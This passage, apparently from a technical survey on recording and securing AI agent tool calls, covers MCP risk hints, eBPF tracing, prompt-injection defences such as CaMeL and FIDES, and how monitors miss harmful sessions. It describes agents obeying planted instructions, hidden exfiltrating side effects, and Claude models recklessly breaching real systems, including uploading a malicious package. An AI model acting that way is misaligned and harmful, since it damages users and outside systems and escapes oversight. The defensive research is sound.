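Yeats and colleagues tried to detect the mistakes with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces text. Each probe used the hidden state at the end of a tool call to estimate how likely the call was to be wrong. The researchers left out models that made mistakes in more than about a fifth of the tasks. For most of the others, the AUROC was above 0.80, and it averaged about 0.06 higher for the 70-billion-parameter models than for models with about 8 billion. Probes trained on some kinds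 of mistakes could often recognise other kinds, with an AUROC above 0.75 for many models.

A probe set to catch 90% of the mistakes would also flag about 34% of the correct calls for the largest models, and 50% to 60% for the smaller ones. If one of the largest models made 1,000 calls and 100 were wrong, the probe would catch 90 of the mistakes and flag about 306 correct calls, so fewer than one in four flagged calls would be mistakes.

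The main scores combine all categories of mistakes, so they don't show how well the probes detect wrong values. The tests were also small, with about 225 calls per model, of which only about 20 to 35 were mistakes. Like MindGuard, a probe is hard to use on another company's model, because it needs the model's hidden state.

Yeats and colleagues studied mistakes, so their results may not carry over to attacks. When an agent follows planted instructions and sends the file to the outsider, the address is correct according to the text the model has just read. The model's hidden state might therefore resemble its state during a correct call.

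## Side effects that no field records

Even a tool call record with every argument and the full reply covers only what the agent requested and what the tool returned. The tool may also have had side effects, such as changing files or contacting other computers. OpenTelemetry's format, for instance, has no field for either.

Suppose a programming agent calls a tool named `run_tests`, and the tool returns "42 passed". While running the tests, it probably started several processes, wrote temporary files and perhaps downloaded a missing software library. None of this appears in the output, and usually nobody needs it to. But if one of the tests also sent a file of passwords to an outside server, all 42 could still pass, and the call would leave the same record.

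### What a reply leaves open

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) separates the effects that actually occurred from what the agent's software has observed about each attempt, which can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown".

In one example, an agent pays an invoice and never receives an acknowledgment. The payment may have succeeded or failed, but the observation is "unknown" in both cases. If the software tries again, it may pay twice. If it carries on as though the payment had succeeded, the invoice may remain unpaid, and if it requests a refund, it may get one for a payment that never happened. Waiting avoids these mistakes but leaves the task unfinished. No rule can reliably choose the right response, because the record is the same whether or not the payment went through.

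A reply that confirms an action can also leave out much of what happened. Booking a flight is a single operation for the agent, but the company that provides the tool may carry it out in several steps that the agent never sees. Other people may also react to an effect before the agent undoes it. If an agent sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it, both calls can succeed even though the supplier may already have acted on the offer.

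Trofimov and Novikov study failures and leave security violations out of their model. But the same gaps matter for security, because an attacker can cause harm in the part of the action that the record doesn't cover.

### Hidden, delayed and out-of-process effects

A hidden effect is a change that a tool with a harmless name makes but doesn't report in its reply. One example is a test that sends out passwords. The tool's name, its arguments and the success of the call look the same in the record whether or not the effect occurs. A developer may hide an effect unintentionally, by not documenting everything the code does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers disclose when a tool changes data or sends it elsewhere, and that they isolate tools whose behaviour is uncertain.

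A delayed effect happens after the call has ended, possibly after the agent has stopped running. For example, a call might create a file that another program uses the next day. The record of the call is complete and accurate, but any harm occurs in a later event with no obvious connection to the agent.

An out-of-process effect happens in a program that the recorder doesn't monitor. This might be a service already running on the same computer, or software on another company's server. An attack can combine an out-of-process effect with disguise and delay. For example, a harmless-looking call can leave behind a job that the operating system's scheduler runs overnight.

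### Declaring effects in advance

One response is for providers to declare a tool's effects before anyone uses it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had four optional true-or-false hints for this purpose since March 2025. The last column gives plausible values for the email tool from the earlier example.

| Hint | Question | Default | Email tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | False | False |
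| `destructiveHint` | If it changes something, might it destroy and not just add? | True | False |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | False | False |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with an open-ended set of outside entities? | True | True |

The defaults are cautious, so a tool without hints counts as one that may destroy data, do further damage if repeated, and contact anybody.

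However, the questions are coarse. Sending an email adds a message and destroys nothing, so a server could truthfully mark the email tool as non-destructive, although nobody can reliably take an email back. The hints also describe the tool, not the individual call, so they are the same whether the customer list goes to Dana or to the outsider. If a monitor can already identify a tool by name, adding the tool's hints to every record resolves no collisions. The hints could still help with unfamiliar tools, which caused problems for the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested.

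Trofimov and Novikov found that the four hint fields can't fully hold any of the information that software would need to prevent the failures they describe. The idempotence hint comes closest. It can indicate that repeating a payment is safe, but it doesn't supply a key that the payment service could use to recognise the repeat. No hint covers how to check whether an effect occurred or how to undo it.

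### Hints from servers that nobody can vouch for

Whoever runs a server chooses its hints, and could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* therefore has a rule that clients, the programs that connect agents to servers, should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers.

When the hints were first under discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, said the information would be very useful if it were trustworthy, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers entirely.

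This objection is stronger because the defaults already describe the worst case. Any other value reassures the client, which is what a dishonest server's operator would want to do. A client that follows the defaults therefore can't safely learn anything from an untrusted server's hints.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol replied in a March 2026 blog post that the specification compromises by calling everything a hint, treating it as untrusted by default, and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. A company that runs its own servers has good reason to believe their hints, and could let tools marked read-only run without asking for approval. For an unknown server on the internet, the hints are "informational at best". Software that enforces a company's policies can also combine the hints with other evidence, so it doesn't rely entirely on the hints being true.

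This defence of hints from known servers is reasonable, but it partly describes clients that don't exist yet. The maintainers acknowledge that most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust and make no further distinctions. Clients most often use hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. No client lets users filter tools by their hints or shows the hints in its approval prompts.

The maintainers also say that hints don't enforce anything or make a model resist planted instructions. An operator who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox, a restricted environment for running software. Hints about one tool can't show what it makes possible in combination with others.

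### How much difference the hints make

Trofimov and Novikov counted the hints on 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers, which were all the servers in the official MCP registry that returned a list of tools over the internet in July 2026. They found at least one hint on 74.0% of the tools, but one publisher had supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on each. Without that publisher, 52.8% of the tools had at least one hint. In a different sample, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations, the part of a tool's definition that holds the hints, on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

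Many of the values that servers provide carry no information. The destructive hint is meaningful only for tools that aren't read-only, and just 12.9% of the tools in the registry had a meaningful value for it. Only 3.1% were marked as possibly destructive.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to the hints on the agent's side by tracing how 41 open-source hosts, the applications or software kits that run the model and forward its calls, handle an ordinary tool call by default. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive makes no difference, because the host either asks for approval anyway or never asks. Of the other two, Codex CLI uses the hints to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code leaves that decision to a language model. The read-only hint affects some other hosts. VS Code, for example, normally asks for approval, but not for tools marked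 as read-only.

By default, 32 of the 41 hosts had no approval step. The team tested the consequences with four software kits from this group and a server whose tool for deleting notes had a hint marking it as destructive. The user asked the agent to delete one note, and the list of notes contained planted instructions to delete another. In 400 runs with five inexpensive models, the agents tried to delete the second note 180 times and succeeded every time. One model never tried. The hint offered no protection because nothing in these kits acted on it.

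The defaults could matter a great deal if hosts followed them. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications among the hosts, and in 60.7% of the pairs no person had to approve the call. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked about each tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive. But users would also face many more unnecessary prompts. For tools that looked destructive but weren't, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The study didn't examine whether people would read that many prompts.

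The 60.7% falls to 47.5% when seven closed-source applications, which the team assessed from their documentation, are included. The 5.4% is probably too low, because the sample came from tools that a simple program had flagged as possibly destructive, and that program missed most destructive tools. With an allowance for the missed tools, the share would be at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

Asking a person to approve each action wouldn't reveal a hidden side effect. For a `run_tests` call, they would see a familiar name and ordinary arguments, and would probably approve it.

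### Proposals for further hints

In March 2026, five proposals for new hints or closely related features were open. One, from staff at GitHub and OpenAI, would add information about how trustworthy or sensitive data is. Others would mark secrets or unsafe output. For each proposal, the maintainers asked what a client would do differently and whether the feature would still be useful if some servers made inaccurate declarations. They argued that a proposal that works only when the declaration is true belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it.

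An interest group then formed to discuss the proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* (April 2026) lists four drafts on the group's agenda, including the one on trust and sensitivity. Another draft would add checks before a call, which could address the problem that a single hint covers every use of a tool. The group can only make recommendations.

None of the proposals had become part of the protocol by November 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to the tool hints in the July specification, and the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, with entries as recent as September, contains no new hint. The roadmap of 16 November, which sets the next release for 30 March 2027, does not include risk hints among its priorities. Its "primitive annotations" item covers the intended audience and priority of content, not risk. Older proposals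 remain valid, but each needs a sponsor before its next formal review.

### Matching the model's messages to system events

Operators who don't want to rely on declarations can record effects as they happen. AgentSight, a system Zheng and colleagues released in 2025, does this from outside the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel.

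One set of these programs attaches to the agent's encryption library and copies messages to the model before they are encrypted and messages from the model after they are decrypted. Another set records events such as programs starting, files opening and connections to other machines. To limit the volume, the kernel passes on only events from the agent's process and the processes it starts, directly or indirectly.

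AgentSight then links the model's replies to the events by tracing the chain of processes back to the agent, looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply, and searching system calls for file names, web addresses or commands from the reply. In the `run_tests` example, the chain of processes would be the most useful, because the process that opened the password file would still be a descendant of the agent. The text search would find no match because the model never wrote the file's name, and the time window may be too short because a test can run for minutes after the reply.

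Finally, a second language model checks whether the linked events fit the agent's task. In the attack that produced the 521 events mentioned earlier, a web page contained planted instructions, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server while building a program. The second model flagged this as inconsistent with the agent's goal. In another case, it identified an agent that kept repeating a failed web search. In a third, 3,153 merged events from six programming agents showed that the agents sometimes delayed each other by locking shared files.

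These cases show that the method can work, but not how often. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many harmless sessions the second model would flag, which matters because programming agents constantly open files and connect to servers for legitimate reasons.

Across three programming tasks, AgentSight increased completion times by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%. Each figure is based on only three runs per setting.

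### Labels that outlast the agent's process

AgentSight's filter leaves out programs that don't descend from the agent. If the agent creates a scheduled job, the system's scheduler starts it later, so the new process descends from the scheduler. Provenance graphs can connect the two processes through the job's file, but they typically trace the job to the agent's whole session and not to a particular exchange with the model.

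Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, address this by attaching the link to the things an agent touches. AgentLoupe also uses eBPF and also captures the model's messages. Whenever the agent sends its model a new, independent prompt, the software assigns a number to that exchange, and the number spreads as a label:

- A new process inherits the label of the process that started it.
- A file takes the label of a process that writes to it.
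- A process takes the label of a file that it opens or runs.
- A network connection takes the label of a process that sends data over it, and passes it to a process that receives the data.

Suppose exchange 7 leads an agent to write a script, which gets label 7. When the scheduler runs the script the next morning, the new process takes label 7 from the file, and any connection the process makes also gets that label. An investigator can look up exchange 7 and read what the user and the model wrote.

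Without limits, labels could soon cover most of the computer. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new label for each new prompt and records a reference to the old one. It also prevents older labels from replacing newer ones. It blocks labels from crossing between sessions but logs the attempts. Users can exclude noisy sources or set labels to expire.

Bao and colleagues tried AgentLoupe on two attacks. In one, an agent set up a scheduled job that later opened a connection giving an outsider control of the computer. AgentLoupe recorded 165 events and traced the connection back to the request that led to the job. In the other, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a file of standing guidance for agents, and an agent in a later session read the file and obeyed. AgentLoupe recorded 126 events and linked the two sessions through the file. A language model that reviewed the linked events rated both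 cases as serious threats.

The researchers argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed these links. They list a direct comparison on such attacks as future work. They did measure how much each system slowed an agent down, averaging five runs per task:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe with label spreading off | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
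| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The slightly negative figure reflects random variation, since recording can't make compilation faster. Even so, spreading the labels seems to account for most of AgentLoupe's overhead on the last two tasks.

Bao and colleagues state that they haven't measured how often a label reaches something unrelated to the agent, or how often it fails to follow a real connection. For example, a backup program that opens a file an agent wrote takes the agent's label. Under the basic rules, the program's later output would also get the label, even if it had nothing to do with the agent, unless one of the safeguards prevented it. Real connections could be missed because the labels are held in the kernel's memory, and a restart would erase them unless the software had saved them. Some operating system interfaces also let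 programs act without making the calls that a recorder watches.

Both test cases were attacks, so they don't show how the reviewing model would respond to harmless delayed effects. Agents also schedule jobs that users want, such as weekly backups. AgentLoupe can show which request led to a job, but someone still has to decide whether the user wanted that job.

### Effects on other computers

Both systems run on the agent's computer, which limits what they can record. The table compares them with an ordinary tool call record for three variations on the password example. The entries for AgentSight and AgentLoupe are inferred from their designs because nobody has tested either system on these cases.

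| What happens | Tool call record | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test sends out the password file during the call | "42 passed" | File and connection, linked to the agent | File and connection, linked to the exchange |
| A test leaves a job that sends the file the next day | "42 passed" | The creation of the job, but not its later actions | The job and its later connection, linked to the exchange |
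| The tests run on another company's server, which passes on a password it received with the code | "42 passed" | A connection to that company | A connection to that company, linked to the exchange |

In the last case, the harm happens entirely on the other company's server. Information about it has to come from that company, and the protocol provides only limited ways to ask. An MCP feature called tasks gives the agent's software a handle it can use later to check whether a long operation has finished. In July 2026 the maintainers moved this feature from the core protocol to an optional extension. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the handle can get lost before it arrives, and that cancelling a task doesn't undo what it has already done. The final status of a task also wouldn't include side effects that the provider doesn't report.

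## The request and the circumstances that make an action harmful

Even a record that contains every argument of a call, the full reply and all the side effects may not show whether the call was harmful.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to send the firm's price list to Lee, who works for a supplier. The agent opens `prices.csv` and emails it to Lee. On another day the manager asks only for a summary of the supplier's web page. The page contains planted instructions to send Lee the price list, and the agent follows them. The file, the address, the tool's reply and the outcome are the same both times, but the manager asked for the email only the first time.

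| Circumstance | Sent at the manager's request | Sent because of the web page |
|---|---|---|
| What the manager asked for | "Send Lee the price list" | "Summarise the supplier's page" |
| Where the instruction and address came from | The manager | The web page |
| What else the agent had read | Nothing from outside the firm | A page that the supplier controls |

Argument manipulation can leave an unfamiliar value in the record, but here the address is one the firm uses every week.

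### Instructions planted in ordinary content

The second case is an indirect prompt injection. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that a language model receives the user's request and the material its tools return as one sequence of text, and can't reliably tell which parts to obey. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which also mixes trusted commands with untrusted data.

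This class of attack is defined by how the instructions reach the agent, whatever the agent then does. An injection can make the agent send a payment, delete a file, or do almost anything else it can do for its user, so a list of suspicious calls can't cover the class.

Researchers often test defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace messaging) environments. It has 70 tools and 97 ordinary tasks, such as counting the day's appointments. Researchers attack the agent by planting instructions in the data it reads for a second, harmful task, such as sending a security code to an outsider. They measure how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

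*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example of a flaw in the benchmark. The planted text replaces the details of a bill that the user wants to pay, so even a perfect defence would fail the task. The completion rates below therefore come from sessions without an attack.

### Policies written from the user's request

If the appropriate calls depend on the request, software can try to derive the permitted calls from it. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe a system called Conseca that does this before the agent starts work. A language model reads the request, the tools' documentation and context the developer has chosen to trust. In the prototype, this context included email addresses and the names of files and folders. The model never reads the contents of the emails or files, so text planted there can't influence which calls are permitted.

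For each tool, the model writes rules for whether the agent may use it and what the arguments must look like, along with a reason a person can check. Ordinary software then compares every proposed call with these rules. If the software blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and can try something else.

In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The resulting policy allows emails from Alice to work addresses with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids deleting anything. In the price list example, a request for a summary should produce a policy that forbids outgoing email, so the software would block the email in that session but allow an identical one if the manager had asked for it.

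Tsai and Bagdasarian tried four policies on 20 tasks involving files and email:

| Policy | Tasks completed (of 20, average of five runs) | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: anything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

In one test of Conseca, the mailbox contained an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to a work address. Forwarding them is reasonable if the user has told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, but not if the user only wants the mailbox sorted into categories. Without a policy, the agent forwarded messages even when it was supposed to be sorting. Conseca blocked the forwarding for every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails".

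So the same action received different verdicts depending on the request, which neither fixed policy could achieve. But the test was a demonstration with one planted email and 20 invented tasks, and Tsai and Bagdasarian say a thorough evaluation would need data from real use. The agent also ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its completion rates are a poor guide to how current agents would perform.

Vague requests remain a problem. The word "urgent" in a subject line is only a rough sign of urgency, and the policy in the example would block a reply headed "Re: server down". Some requests also leave the important details to a document. If the user writes "carry out the tasks in my manager's email", the right actions depend on text that the language model writing the policy must not read, so it has to guess and may permit too much or too little. In the forwarding test, the one permitted case was safe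 only if the instructions in the urgent emails should have been followed.

A policy can also miss an argument because of the argument's name. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a check that looked for recipients in a fixed list of fields, all with singular names such as `recipient` and `to`. AgentDojo's email tool uses `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`, so the list didn't cover them.

### Labels that record where data came from

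Another approach is to record where each value came from and check this before a call goes ahead. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft, use labels this way to decide whether to allow an action. AgentLoupe uses its labels after the action, to trace it to its origin.

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, with two language models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it would handle a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder:

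1. A privileged model, which reads only the request, writes a short program of tool calls.
2. The program fetches the email, which gets a label showing that it came from an untrusted source.
3. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads the email and returns an address. The address inherits the email's label.
4. Before the program sends the reminder, CaMeL checks the address and its label against a policy. It might allow a known address and ask the user about any other.

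The labels matter because separating the two models keeps planted text from adding a step to the program, but the text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the labels in FIDES more formally. Each value has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people who may read it. If the agent combines values x and y, the result is untrusted if either of them was. For confidentiality, the permitted readers R are those who may read both:

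R(x and y combined) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

For instance, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES can apply two rules before each call. A call with consequences may proceed only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. A firm can loosen the first rule, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted message text.

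Labels are hard to track through a language model because nobody can say exactly which parts of the input influenced the output. Costa and colleagues therefore give the output the labels of everything the model read. A single untrusted web page would then make every later decision untrusted. To prevent this, their system, FIDES, stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without reading the text.

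If the planning model needs a fact from the hidden text, a second model without tools can extract it. FIDES can limit the answer to yes or no, which gives an attacker at most one bit of influence, and a policy may accept that risk. The researchers did not test this last feature because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

In the price list example, FIDES would first try to keep the web page's text away from the planning model so that the model never read the planted instructions. If the model did read them, its next calls would count as untrusted, and the first rule would block the email. In the other session, the instruction came from the manager, so the email could go out.

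### Fewer attacks and fewer completed tasks

Using GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent without checks. FIDES with its checks switched off allowed 21. With policy checks, they counted none against either agent. (AgentDojo's own scoring still gave three successes against FIDES. The researchers rejected such cases mainly because the software had blocked the call, the policy permitted the action, or the attack had altered only some text.)

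The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Average task completion across the four environments fell from 84% to 42% when the ordinary agent had to pass the checks, and FIDES raised it only to 50%. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

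Some failures were GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names, but in most cases the checks worked as designed. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The user wants the agent to rely on that file, but a genuine bill's details and an attacker's instructions in the same file would have the same label, because the label shows where a value came from, not whether the user meant the agent to act on it.

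Published results for CaMeL vary more. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an AgentDojo run with CaMeL's released code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports nearly the same figures. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks "while maintaining comparable task performance".

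Differences in the set-up may explain some of this. Garby, Gordon and Sands report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). CaMeL also needs unusually detailed tool descriptions, because the privileged model has to write its program before any tool has returned any output. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues had to add the output format to every tool description to get reasonable results (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

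They also tested newer models in a setup where one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These runs used no security policies, so based on Garby and colleagues' evidence, full protection could reduce task completion considerably more.

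### When labels are wrong or get lost

Somebody has to decide which sources FIDES should trust. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it. This made the test clear, but a firm doesn't know in advance where an attack will come from. If it labels its shared calendar as trusted and outsiders can add events, FIDES will follow its rules correctly but treat the outsiders' text as trusted.

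The checks also protect some arguments more than others. If a policy allows untrusted text in messages, planted instructions could make the second model write an empty or misleading summary, and the agent would then send it to the right person.

Tracking can fail even if all the original labels are correct. Suppose a program changes a note only when a secret account balance is low. If the balance is high, anyone who reads the unchanged note can infer something about the balance. CaMeL updates labels only for the steps a program carries out, so the unchanged note stays public, as Garby and colleagues point out. FIDES isn't meant to prevent indirect leaks of this kind, because a stricter rule would forbid too many useful calls.

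Garby and colleagues built a programming language for agents that tracks such flows, and proved its main security properties in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without policy checks. The proof covers how labels spread but doesn't establish that the right labels were chosen.

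Labels can also get lost between agents. When one CaMeL agent gives another a task, the second treats the whole message as its user's request, including any untrusted text in it. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending untrusted values separately, with their labels. They tested five models on 949 attacks each in a version of AgentDojo with several agents:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded (average) |
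|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with labels kept between agents | 0.0% |

Every attack in the 0.2% succeeded because of a lost label. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that attacks adapted to a model may succeed more often than a fixed set.

When a label isn't enough to decide whether to allow an action, CaMeL can prompt the user to approve it. Willison doubts this will work well if it happens often, because people who have to approve many actions start approving everything. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, which Willison finds hard even after two decades of work on application security.

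### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

The risk of a call also depends on what else the agent can do and has already done. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the private data and send it out, using only tools that its user needs for ordinary work. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack or makes it harder.

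Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found leaks of this kind, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the specific route through which data leaked. But users can recreate the problem by combining tools from several providers, and no single vendor can fix that. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol likewise describe risk as a property of the session, so a tool that searches emails, for example, is neither safe nor dangerous on its own.

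The maintainers quote a suggestion that software should track what a session has accessed. Once the agent has read untrusted content, the software would block any call that could send data out, or ask the user first. This might take only two bits of memory, one for private data and one for untrusted content, but the software must know which capabilities each tool provides.

In the price list example, the rule would stop the harmful email, because the agent had read the supplier's page, and allow the other one. But it would also stop the agent from sending Lee the price list at the manager's request if the agent had already summarized the page for the manager in the same session.

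The FIDES results suggest how often this might happen. The ordinary agent with checks followed a similar rule, since any untrusted text it read made its later calls untrusted. It completed 20% of the Slack tasks, compared with 93% without the checks.

### Harmful sequences of harmless steps

A sequence can be harmful without those three capabilities. Copying a folder, checking the copy and deleting the original are all routine, but they amount to sabotage if the agent then deletes the copy. A monitor that judges one call at a time might not flag any of these calls.

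*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) contains 2,653 tasks whose steps look legitimate individually but together cause harm, including data theft and destruction. Many of the tasks look like debugging or maintenance. The researchers ran them in three agent programs with mostly open models, and another language model read each complete session to judge whether harm had resulted. The share of harmful sessions ranged from 20% for Qwen2.5-72B to 83% for GLM-4.6, both running in Claude Code.

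The agent program made a large difference for some models. Kimi-K2 produced harm in 25% of sessions in Claude Code and 71% in OpenClaw. For its successor, Kimi-K2.5, the rates were 78% in Claude Code and 50% in OpenClaw. Of the six models that Feng and colleagues ran in both programs, three produced harm more often in Claude Code, which contradicts their conclusion that the rates were consistently higher in OpenClaw.

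These figures measure how often agents complete such sequences, not how often a monitor would notice them. *StepSafe* (2026) compares monitors more directly. Of the open-source monitors it compares, ShieldAgent and AgentDoG, which judge whole sessions, let the least harm through, but they flagged 65.3% and 58.7% of the safe sessions. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions were harmful, ShieldAgent would flag about 640 of the 980 safe ones.

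A monitor also has to act in time. Of 1,260 harmful sessions, StepSafe's own monitor missed 10.9% and intervened in 29.3% at the last moment when it could still prevent the harm. In the rest, it intervened either earlier, which may interrupt legitimate work, or too late.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Sometimes the missing circumstance is the system a call reaches. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a practice machine and find hidden information. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

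In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. On an isolated copy of PyPI, the same upload could have been a harmless part of the exercise. The harm depended on where the network connection led, which was not part of the call. A field for internet access would have helped only if the recorder had tested the connection instead of copying the value from the instructions.

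Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them as closer to operational failures. The September assessment also attributes the incidents to misaligned behaviour, namely biased interpretation of the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task.

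The sessions contained evidence about whether the systems were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, they judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

For Claude Opus 4.7, the important missing fact was whether it had permission. In its reasoning, the model described the target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed parts of the session with extra evidence and measured how often the model kept engaging with the company's system, counting even the reading of public pages.

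| Evidence added | Continued to engage |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | About 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models, as is standard in such tests, and the company doesn't describe the incidents as a monitoring failure. It later tested whether several monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its new blocking monitors, designed to detect escapes from test environments, caught them reliably. Claude Code's classifier, which checks actions before they run, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's session looked like an ordinary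 exercise, and the classifier had instructions not to block intended exercises.

A monitor that reviews finished sessions flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When the monitor wasn't shown the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. By contrast, the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if the model hadn't eventually described the harm in its reasoning, perhaps because the harm was hard to recognise from the rest of the transcript. Whether recording the reasoning helps therefore depends on whether it describes the environment correctly.

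Anthropic also searched about 481 million older transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the search selected and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Anthropic could run this search only because it had kept the text.

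## What fixed fields protect, and what richer records cost

The agent opened `customers.csv` before emailing the customer list to Dana. A recorder that stored every reply would have copied the whole list into a log, where the engineers who maintain the firm's software could read it. Narrow records miss many attacks, but they also avoid exposing data in this way.

### Privacy, storage and speed

OpenTelemetry leaves the text of prompts, arguments and replies out of its records by default because it is often sensitive and large. Regulations may restrict how a firm stores this text, and not everyone who needs operational data should have access to user data. An older version of the format, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required only that recording software let users switch the content off. It also noted that sending large amounts of data to a log can slow an application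 down.

OpenTelemetry gives no figures for storage, but text can accumulate quickly in its format. The field for the model's input holds the chat history, which an agent typically resends to its model at every step. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the session is 50,000 tokens long, but the 50 input fields contain 1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 50,000 = 1,275,000 tokens, about 25 times as much. Recording software can shorten the messages, but then some of the text is lost again.

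The measured slowdowns are less of an obstacle, since AgentSight and the models of system call arguments both ran with modest overhead. Having a language model read the content afterwards usually takes more compute.

### Records that simple rules can check

A program can count the emails an agent sent in an hour or block every payment above a limit, and an administrator can predict what such a rule will do. Predicting what a language model will do when it reads free text is much harder. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses both fixed rules and a language model. According to Anthropic, an organisation's fixed rules for blocking an action or asking the user take effect before the model assesses the action, so the model can't overrule them.

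Fixed fields also make it possible to test whether different tool calls look the same to a reviewer. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a card that shows a person the tool call they are about to approve. The card displays each value with its type, so the word "true" looks different from the logical value true. An automated test checks that calls with different digests (short codes computed from their content) produce different cards. The card also lists every recipient and checks whether each one is new. It hides the agent's own explanation by default and labels it as untrusted.

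Nobody can run an equivalent test on free-text summaries, because comparing their wording doesn't reliably show whether they differ in anything that matters.

### Monitors misled by what they read

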